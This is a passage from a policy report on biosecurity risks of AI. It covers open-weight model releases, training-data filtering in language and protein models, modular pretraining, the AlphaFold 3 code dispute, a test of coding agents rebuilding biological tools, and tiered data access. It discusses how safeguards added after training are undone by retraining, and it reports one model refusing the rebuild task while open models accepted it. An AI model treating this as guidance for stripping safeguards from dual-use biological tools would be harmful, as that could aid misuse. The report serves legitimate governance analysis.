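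None of the trials was designed to measure help from open-weight models. The Active Site participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all the models that Zhang, Knight and colleagues name are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own closed models. The results still bear on open weights because the Active Site models ran without their usual safety filters, much as a downloaded model would. The best open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests, so it is reasonable to expect them to help novices at least as much, though confirming this would require a trial.

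The trials also provide little evidence about the people experts fear most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. Specialists may gain mostly speed, and a well-equipped group can use even modest help.

### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

OpenAI had to weigh these questions in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan and colleagues report that it delayed the release over safety concerns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could alter the models and that the company could not revoke access.

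OpenAI first asked whether someone could modify the larger model until it reached "High" biological capability, the level at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Its staff tested a version altered to show the worst case, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It decided the release would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered version.

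A companion paper by OpenAI's researchers, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), gives the second answer a little less firmly, finding that gpt-oss may marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. The altered version also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Zhang's June 2026 paper reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

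OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, and the answer depended heavily on what DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published. If OpenAI had been the first company to release such a model, the same test results would have indicated a much larger increase in risk. The first question set a limit that did not depend on other companies, so it protects better against a series of releases that each add a little risk. But OpenAI had chosen that limit itself, and its models were already close to it. Only a month earlier, the company had begun treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology.

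METR (2025), an outside group, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether people could modify the model for misuse, but did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data (Fortune, 2025). Even careful tests can miss something, and a developer can't recall the weights if a later method makes the model more capable than the tests showed. The danger from this model has probably shrunk, because people can now download much better open-weight models.

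### How far open-weight models are behind

Checks on closed models restrict only abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, so how long they remain useful depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Zhang cites later estimates of six months to a year.

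The gap now looks shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap for cybersecurity. The estimates use different methods, so they don't form a precise trend, and neither of the recent ones measures biology. However, o3 and gpt-oss came out less than four months apart and did almost equally well on the questions about laboratory knowledge, which suggests that the gap in biology can be small.

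Suppose a company releases a model in January with a new ability that could help someone cause harm, and lets only vetted scientists use it. If open-weight models are three months behind, a person who failed the check could get a similar ability from one of them in April. If they are a year behind, the restriction would work until the following January. Once an open-weight model has caught up, the company's checks still burden honest users but no longer keep the ability from anyone who can run the open-weight model.

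By the time open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the company will usually have released a better one, which its checks can protect. Restrictions on closed models can therefore control access to the newest abilities for a few months at a time. This helps a lot if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the newest closed models and if governments and companies use the time to improve DNA screening, prepare vaccines and find out what those models can do. It helps much less if nobody prepares, or if open-weight models already have the abilities that matter.

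Closed-model developers can't extend this period by tightening their own rules, because they don't control when other developers publish weights. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under special protections over concerns that it might be used to develop weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile published the weights of its R1 model, and the May update scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous.

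The length of the gap thus depends partly on the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. If they all released their models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, there would be more time between the first signs of a dangerous ability and the day anyone could download a model that has it, but a single company that published its weights immediately would shorten that time for everyone.

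## Leaving dangerous data out before releasing weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses it, but can limit what it learns by leaving dangerous data out of its training. Scientists can then run and adapt the model on their own computers, ideally without anyone gaining the ability that worried the developer.

### Why exclusion should outlast refusals

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights only needs to remove the refusals. If the dangerous material was left out of the training data, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how hard it is to undo by altering the model.

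O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deep Ignorance*, using language models with 6.9 billion weights. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained otherwise identical models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Software flagged documents by searching for a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

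The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions about dual-use biology, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. They also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The result was similar when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary, harmless text. Safeguards added after the initial training quickly wore off, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

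Leaving dangerous data out of training doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the information this way could read it without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a model can explain the information to someone who wouldn't have understood it. Adding a second safeguard after training helped with this problem, but no combination the researchers tried resisted every attack.

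They also concede that a tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards is still modest. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be collecting good training material, rather than paying for computing power. One research group spent more than $200,000 on a collection of harmless stand-in material and accompanying test questions, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Leaving data out seems to work better for biology than for some other problems. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere in the training data, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents.

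Filters can also be more selective than these were. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant fragments of text instead of whole documents. This was a better way to remove unwanted abilities while keeping the others, and it worked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument because their software selects text by its subject rather than by whether it would give the model a dangerous ability. They also warn that the improvement with size might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a lot from the few passages that a filter misses.

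### What the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

The developers of two of the best-known biological AI tools left potentially dangerous data out of training. One is ESM3-open, the smaller, downloadable version of EvolutionaryScale's protein model, which has 1.4 billion weights compared with 98 billion in the largest version. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

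The card gives safety as the reason for leaving the data out. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the announcement of the model, explains why the company published the weights at all. It argues that sharing research and code speeds up science and helps people understand and reduce the risks, and it commits the company to testing models for risk before release and taking precautions.

ESM3-open also has light authentication. People who want the weights must fill in a form with their name, country, role, affiliation and intended use, and accept a noncommercial licence. The model card mentions no check on their answers, so the form probably does more to inform the company about its users than to keep anyone out.

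Evo 2 is a model of DNA built by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA, with several universities. The largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The developers made the weights, code and training data public in February 2025. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), they left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because of the possible ethical and safety risks.

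Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. They didn't want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. Experts had raised concerns about misuse after the release of the first Evo model, and the developers worked with some of those experts on the exclusion.

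The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the excluded kind of sequence. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although the same method worked well for bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to make the model generate such viral proteins, its output was effectively random.

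These checks describe the model as released. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that later training might get around the exclusion, and Chan and colleagues cite a study that found it partly can. The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that tests before release should account for what a model might gain from additional biological data. It adds that outsiders can't easily judge this when the data belong to a company or a government.

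A ban on further training would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a March 2026 update, describes how one group adapted the model into a version that needs far less computing power, to study how DNA folds inside cells. By then people had downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from one site alone. The Arc Institute expects such models to need more safety work as they become more capable.

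### Protein models trained with and without viruses

The tests of Evo 2 could not show how well the model would have predicted viral sequences without the exclusion, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version for comparison. The AI Security Institute and researchers from Oxford, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and other organisations made this comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

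The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3. At each size, it trained one model on the full collection of proteins and others on collections without viral proteins. Models of the same size had the same design and amount of training, so any difference in their scores should come mainly from the missing data.

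In one set of tests, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. For the largest models, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 tests of viral proteins by 0.124 but hardly changed the average on 186 tests of other proteins.

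Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The average fall was 0.068 at 650 million weights, but it was too small to distinguish from chance in the smaller models because they predicted viral mutations badly whatever data they had. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained on all the data gained 0.196 on the viral tests and filtered models gained 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on the other proteins. A developer who builds a larger filtered model can therefore expect almost the full improvement on ordinary proteins and about a third of it on viral ones.

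The researchers also compared broad and narrow exclusions in models with 650 million weights. The narrowest exclusion removed about 0.1 percent of the collection and the broadest nearly 5 percent. The broadest had about 1.6 times as much effect on the models' ability to fill in missing parts of viral proteins, and did not noticeably harm their work on other proteins. A developer who cares mainly about nonviral proteins therefore loses little by using a broad exclusion.

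Further training restored almost all of the lost performance at modest cost, although the cost rose with the size of the model.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested a single design, so the exact figures could differ for other tools. The fall in scores also varied widely around the average, and some groups of viruses showed almost none. On the other hand, they trained the models for less time than the original ESM-2, and the effect of leaving data out was still growing when training stopped. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, an ability that vaccine researchers need too. Nobody has yet worked out how much a given fall in the scores would reduce the risk of an attack.

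As with language models, excluding data weakened the models' abilities in the intended subject, left their other abilities almost intact, and worked better as models grew. The main difference is that an attacker could get the missing data more easily, because the protein sequences in this study are mostly public, whereas O'Brien and colleagues rely partly on the expense of collecting suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the language-model safeguard would be cheap to undo for someone who already had the right data and skills.

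Excluding data also makes a model less useful to honest users. According to EvolutionaryScale's announcement, scientists had used earlier ESM models to spot dangerous variants of a virus before health authorities classified them as dangerous. A model trained on little viral data is a worse starting point for such work. For Marta, the imaginary postdoc who works on vaccines, the public version would be weakest on the proteins she studies.

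### A removable part for verified users

A developer could train two models, one without the dangerous data for public release and one with it for users who pass a check. Training both is affordable for a small protein model but not for a leading language model, and the cost multiplies if the developer wants separate versions for virologists, security researchers and others.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get all the versions from one training run. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The main network learns from ordinary text as usual. For virology text, they switch on the virology module, which learns from all of that text, while the main network learns from only part of it. Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, so the developer can remove most of the ability by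 deleting the module.

The researchers first tried this on two million computer-generated children's stories sorted by topic. They scored each model against an ordinary model's training, so a score of 0.61 on a topic means that the model does as well as an ordinary model that has completed 61 percent of its training. In one example, the modular model scored 0.99 on the topic it was meant to keep and 0.61 on a topic whose module was switched off. A separate model trained without the removed topic scored 0.65 on it. The last two scores are well above zero because a model trained on English text can still predict text on an unfamiliar topic reasonably well.

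They then trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single modular model closely matched five separately filtered ones with about a fifth of the training compute, and this held for models of up to 5 billion weights. Because the developer can switch the four modules on in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions. Restoring a removed module's knowledge through retraining was about as hard as restoring filtered knowledge.

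The method even beat ordinary filtering when the labels were incomplete. When half of the training data was unlabelled, filtered models still learned much of the forbidden material and scored 0.85 on it, while the modular model scored 0.60. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the network learns from unlabelled virology text. This could be a considerable advantage in practice, because no developer can find every dangerous document among billions.

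Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for authorised users. They don't know whether the method works in the largest models or survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predict text, but didn't test how much the models would help with a real task. Perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily, as they often do in virology.

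*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects to modular approaches in general because withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of an open release. It also argues that sending the withheld parts securely to approved users becomes impractical as the number of models and access levels grows. This second objection is weaker if the developer keeps the complete model on its own computers and gives verified users access through accounts, since it then doesn't have to send them any sensitive modules. The first objection still applies, because the developer still decides which scientists can use the complete model. But compared with an ordinary filtered release, the public loses nothing and verified scientists gain a better tool.

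### Whether exclusion is enough to justify release

The release of Evo 2 comes closest to treating data exclusion as a sufficient safeguard. Its developers left out the data they considered dangerous, tested the model, and released everything else publicly. They had good reasons to do so in early 2025, because the exclusion clearly weakened the model on human viruses and few people had the skills to retrain a model of that size. Coding agents have since reduced the skill needed.

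O'Brien and colleagues consider excluding dangerous data a promising defence to combine with others, and OpenAI combined it with other precautions for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that exclusion can support user authentication on hosted services. A company could train a model without dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving a trusted user. Someone who tricked the public version into answering would then get little of value.

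Maiwald and colleagues conclude that excluding dangerous data is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Chan and colleagues also consider exclusion insufficient alone. Both disagree only slightly with O'Brien and colleagues, since all three groups think exclusion has some use but is not enough. What a developer should do depends mostly on how dangerous the complete model would be. If it would add little to what people can already do, exclusion is an extra precaution that takes little effort, and the developer can reasonably make the weights public. If it would add a lot, any group with the data and skill to retrain a filtered version with public weights could restore most of the danger.

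GovAI bases its recommendations on the same conclusion. It wants developers of potentially dangerous biological tools to go beyond filtering and set up trusted access, with "know your customer" checks on users. It also asks them to consider whether a safeguard will still hold as coding agents improve. At a minimum, it wants them to run biosecurity tests before publishing weights. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run such tests, but developers have done so for fewer than 2.5 percent of model releases. ESM3 and Evo 2 are among the exceptions.

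GovAI recommends that companies that make language models test whether their agents could help someone modify a biological tool or build a new one. Most of these companies already test whether a model gives out dangerous information or helps people operate existing tools. GovAI suggests that their filters should also cover risky modifications, and that they could limit help with such work to vetted users. These restrictions would be difficult to enforce fairly, because a scientist adapting a protein model for a vaccine project and someone removing a safeguard may ask an agent for very similar code.

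GovAI advises governments to put more effort into protections that don't depend on the software. It recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders, oversight of laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and restrictions on the most dangerous new pathogen datasets.

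## What publishing or withholding code changes

A developer who keeps a model's weights private still has to decide whether to publish the model's code. The code can help an outsider train a similar model, although it doesn't contain the abilities the model learned in training. How much it helps depends on what else is public and how hard it would be to write the code from scratch.

### What an outsider gets from code alone

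Someone who reads a model's code can see exactly how the developers arranged the network and prepared the data and, if they published the training code, how they trained the model. A careful reader can also check some of the developers' claims, and may find that the paper left out an important step or that the developers accidentally tested the model on examples from its training data. But the reader needs the weights, or a newly trained model, to confirm the reported scores.

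| What the developers publish | What an outsider still has to do to get a similar model |
|---|---|
| A paper | Write the code, collect the data and train the model |
| A paper and the code for running the model | Write the training code, collect the data and train the model |
| A paper and all the code | Collect the data and train the model |
| A paper, all the code and the data | Train the model |
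| All of these and the weights | Nothing |

Suppose that training Heron, the imaginary protein-binding predictor, costs $500, and that a specialist would need four months to write the code and one month to collect the data. Publishing the code saves the specialist four of those five months. If the group also publishes the data, anyone with some skill and $500 can soon have a working copy.

Published code helps outsiders less if training costs $5 million. It still saves four months of work, but only a group with $5 million can use it, and such a group can easily pay a programmer for four months. If the training data come from experiments that nobody else has done, the code gives outsiders a good design but no data to train it on.

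Coding agents weaken both the security case for withholding code and the security worry about releasing it, because they make the code faster to write. If an agent could write Heron's code in a day, publishing the code rather than keeping it secret would save an outsider only a day.

The main scientific argument for publishing code is that it lets other researchers reproduce the results. They can also improve the method without first spending months rebuilding it. But a company that has to release its code may prefer not to publish its research at all, and published code gives a head start to anyone who wants to build a harmful version of the model. Scientists, a journal and Google DeepMind argued over most of these points in 2024, when the company published AlphaFold 3 without its code.

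### AlphaFold 3 and the scientists' protest

AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicted the shapes of proteins, and other scientists could download the code and the trained model's weights. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off, described the new model in *Nature* in May 2024. The paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, came with a long technical description and pseudocode (a readable outline of the calculations, which a computer can't run as written), but no code or weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, and only for noncommercial work.

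Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months and waste time and money. Even then, they doubted that anyone could fully confirm the results with such restricted access to the original. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they did not send him the revised version to review.

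For many researchers, the website was a poor substitute for the code. It allowed ten predictions a day at first and later 20, which might be enough for a biologist interested in two or three proteins but not for someone comparing thousands. Users also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so a chemist couldn't test the model on a new drug candidate. Yet one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind.

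Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) covers the journal's decision to publish DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. In it, editor in chief Magdalena Skipper said that *Nature* considers many factors when authors withhold code, including the implications for biosecurity. But one of the paper's senior authors reportedly told the press that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the model's benefits far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks. An opinion piece in Undark notes that the company never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for limiting access.

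DeepMind defended the website as a balance between helping researchers and protecting its business, according to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, which quotes a *Nature* news story. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. The episode is therefore good evidence of how long withholding code can keep a capability exclusive, but little evidence of whether doing so prevents misuse.

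The protest quickly led DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs to promise that they would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. More than 500 people had signed the letter by then, and more than 1,000 had signed by the end of May. In November, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced in *Addendum* that DeepMind had released the code for running the model.

Anyone can download that code for noncommercial use, but at the time of the release only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. Google DeepMind decides each request at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days. Under the request form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, applicants may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier linked to the applicant's form,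 which could help Google trace a leak.

### How others rebuilt it

According to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1 open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*, the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 set off a global race to build a version that companies could use. Researchers at MIT and two companies posted one such version, Boltz-1, in November 2024, the same month DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code.

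In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) say they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from its published description and then made their own changes. They trained the model on public protein structures and on data shared by OpenFold, an earlier project that rebuilt AlphaFold 2. Training took about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3 had needed. They report accuracy matching the best commercial models, and they published the code, data and weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

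Fully open alternatives have kept appearing. In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit group of universities and companies, released the training data, weights and code for OpenFold3. It reports that the model is competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of prediction. A biological resilience programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped lead the work, so presumably at least some people who work on biological threats were comfortable with an open version.

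The rebuilds do not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every task. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, as slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a comparison in which AlphaFold 3 clearly predicted best how antibodies attach to their targets, although it succeeded less than half the time.

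### What withholding achieved and what it cost

Withholding the code and weights gave Isomorphic Labs about six months of using AlphaFold 3 for drug design while its competitors had no open model of similar accuracy. The company also kept a small lead on some tasks for longer. Any security benefit lasted no longer than the commercial one, because a person who can't get AlphaFold 3's weights can download Boltz-1 without filling in a form. The restrictions may even have sped up the development of an unrestricted model by giving drug companies and academics a reason to build one.

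The six-month delay in releasing AlphaFold 3 hindered research in several ways. A reviewer had to judge a major paper without running the model. Several groups spent months rebuilding a model that already existed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University whose group was among them, told GEN that researchers had learned a lot about AlphaFold 2 by studying when it succeeded and failed. They couldn't do the same for AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or somebody reproduced the model.

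Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* evaluated the model through the website during a structure-prediction competition, when nobody outside the company could download it. Hosted access can therefore allow some independent testing of a model's accuracy.

Many scientists also objected to what they saw as a double standard. Academics generally have to supply code with their papers, and AlQuraishi feared that exempting a company would lower standards for everyone. *Nature* replied in an editorial that private companies pay for most of the world's research and publish little of it in journals, so journals should work with them. This is a fair point, since AlphaFold 3 would have been much harder to rebuild if DeepMind had published nothing. But Wankowicz and colleagues thought a paper nobody could reproduce belonged on the company's own website.

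Most withheld code may be harder to replace than AlphaFold 3's was, because many skilled people wanted that model and some had already rebuilt its predecessor. A specialised tool for studying dangerous viruses would attract far less effort, and legitimate researchers who did rebuild it might choose not to publish it. Replacing such a tool would depend more on whether one person with a coding agent can do what took a team of specialists in 2024.

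### A test of whether coding agents can rebuild tools

The UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested this in October 2026. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked four coding agents to rebuild parts of three tools that scientists use for ordinary research:

- A commercial tool that designs small molecules. The researchers don't name it. Its developers have described it in a paper but have not released the code or weights.
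- ProteinMPNN, a 2022 tool that proposes protein sequences to fit a given shape. Its code and weights are public.
- RFdiffusion3, a 2025 tool that generates new protein structures. Its code and weights are also public, and it is the most complex of the three.

In half the attempts, the agent received the full paper describing the tool, and in the other half only the abstract. It had the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts.

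The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure from the original paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score. They also ran the public training code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 for the same 12 hours. The table gives average scores for the attempts with the full paper.

| Who or what built the tool | Commercial molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
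| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | No valid result |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| The original training code, run for 12 hours | Not public | 89% | 0% |

All four agents matched the commercial tool, even when they had only the abstract. Claude Opus 5's best attempt on ProteinMPNN reached 112.5 percent, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached 97.7 percent. An average attempt cost about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

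No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts scored about as well as the original, but they returned known structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent in its best attempt, but its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins, which may have made a high score easier to get.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the value of code. Three of the four agents did slightly or clearly better on ProteinMPNN than the original code did in the same time, so having the code might not have helped them much. But the comparison puts the code at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers ran it as published, without adjusting it for such short training, which an agent with the code could have done.

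The full paper raised the average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2 percent but made no clear difference for the other two tools.

### How far the results go

The agents had the training data from the start, and collecting and cleaning data can be a large part of building a biological tool. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do once somebody has done that work.

The measures were also narrow. For the commercial tool, the researchers counted how many generated molecules were chemically valid, but a valid molecule can still be useless as a drug. The agents concentrated on the measure being scored, while the original developers had wider aims, so a score above 100 percent doesn't mean that the agent built a better tool.

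Memorisation is harder to rule out. ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public for years, and the agents may have learned from them in training. An AI reviewer found signs of such recall in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN and three of the 24 on the commercial tool. The ProteinMPNN test was demanding, but the agents' success on it may partly reflect memory. They probably remembered much less about the commercial tool, but it was the simplest of the three and its measure was easy to score well on.

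The failures on RFdiffusion3 are equally hard to interpret. The original code also scored zero after 12 hours, so the time limit may have been too short for any implementation to succeed. Three tools are too few to show the limits of agents' abilities, and stronger agents are already available.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code is not enough by itself to keep control over what a tool can do. The evidence supports this modest claim. There are three good arguments against the much stronger claim that withholding code no longer protects anything.

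One argument for withholding code is that complex tools are harder to rebuild. Dozens of academics worked on OpenFold's rebuild of AlphaFold 2, and the tools that worry biosecurity experts most may be closer to AlphaFold or RFdiffusion3 than to ProteinMPNN. This argument probably holds for now, but it depends on AI agents not improving much. A person who wants to misuse a tool may also need only one of its functions, which could be easier to rebuild than the whole tool.

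A company can also keep its data and methods private as well as its code. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it says is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. The company published a 27-page report on the system's performance but revealed almost nothing about how it works, so an AI agent has no published description of the method to follow. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance and said that outsiders knew none of the details.

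Scientists disagree about how much private data contributed to IsoDDE. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at a drug company, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to other companies' data, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the data had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-1, doubted that private data were essential and thought open teams could match the results with public data. If Corso is right, keeping its methods secret gives a company a temporary lead. The lead could last much longer if private data were decisive.

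The commercial tool and ProteinMPNN are cheap to train. Someone with one graphics processor is much less of a threat to a developer whose model costs millions of dollars to train, but that protection comes from the training cost and would remain even if the code were public.

Developers could also make their coding agents refuse to help. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5, which declined the work, but the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T accepted it. Such refusals would therefore mainly inconvenience people who prefer the best hosted models. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to test whether their agents can recreate closed biological tools from public papers. Companies could run these tests before releasing each new agent.

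Withholding code delays people who want to copy a complex tool, especially when the methods are also secret. It probably adds little protection when the developer has published a full description, the data are public and training is cheap, as is the case for many biological tools. The developer then gives up most of the scientific benefits of openness for a short delay. A developer seriously worried about misuse would do better to restrict the weights and any unusual data, and could show the code to reviewers in confidence.

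### Why attention is moving to data

An AI agent can write code, and a wealthy group can buy computing power, but new measurements of how a virus behaves require costly laboratory experiments. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore call for more research on controlling access to data.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. They base the proposal partly on how leaving out viral data weakened ESM3 and Evo 2.

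| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users admitted through managed access |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Users with an accredited identity |
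| 3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural versions | Users who pass prescreening |

Data providers would also watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a scientist downloading an unusual amount of data just before leaving a job. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their own code there, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs. Operators could also stop scientists from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

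The system would apply only to newly created data. In an article for NTI, Yassif argues that removing data that are already public would probably be futile and could harm public health work that depends on them. The restrictions would therefore not affect models that people can train on today's public data, including filtered models that somebody retrains on public viral sequences. Yassif adds that most of the data for training future biological models don't exist yet. The restrictions might prevent future models from becoming much more dangerous, if that would require data nobody has collected.

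Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big assumption. They expect laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour to be especially useful for training dangerous models, so the higher levels mostly cover those measurements. But some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the levels would restrict the wrong data and need revising. Yassif also considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough.

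### What open-science supporters object to

The most serious practical objection to restricting data is that sharing it quickly saves lives in an outbreak. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a genuine tension between fast sharing and tiered access. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but scientists may most need one another's data in the first days, before anyone is sure there is one.

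Scientists also have reason to expect delays. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which control access to human genetic data, can take months to decide on a request. Researchers have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem intended to block unpopular research, and they have little chance of winning an appeal.

The burden could build up for Marta, the imaginary vaccine researcher. Suppose she plans to measure how variants of a human virus respond to a vaccine, which would produce level 3 data. She would have to classify the data before collecting them and wait for a committee to confirm her decision. A colleague elsewhere who wanted to use the results would need approval and would have to work in the secure system. If Marta trained a model there, she might not be allowed to take the weights out. Her institute of fifteen people could not afford to build its own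 secure system.

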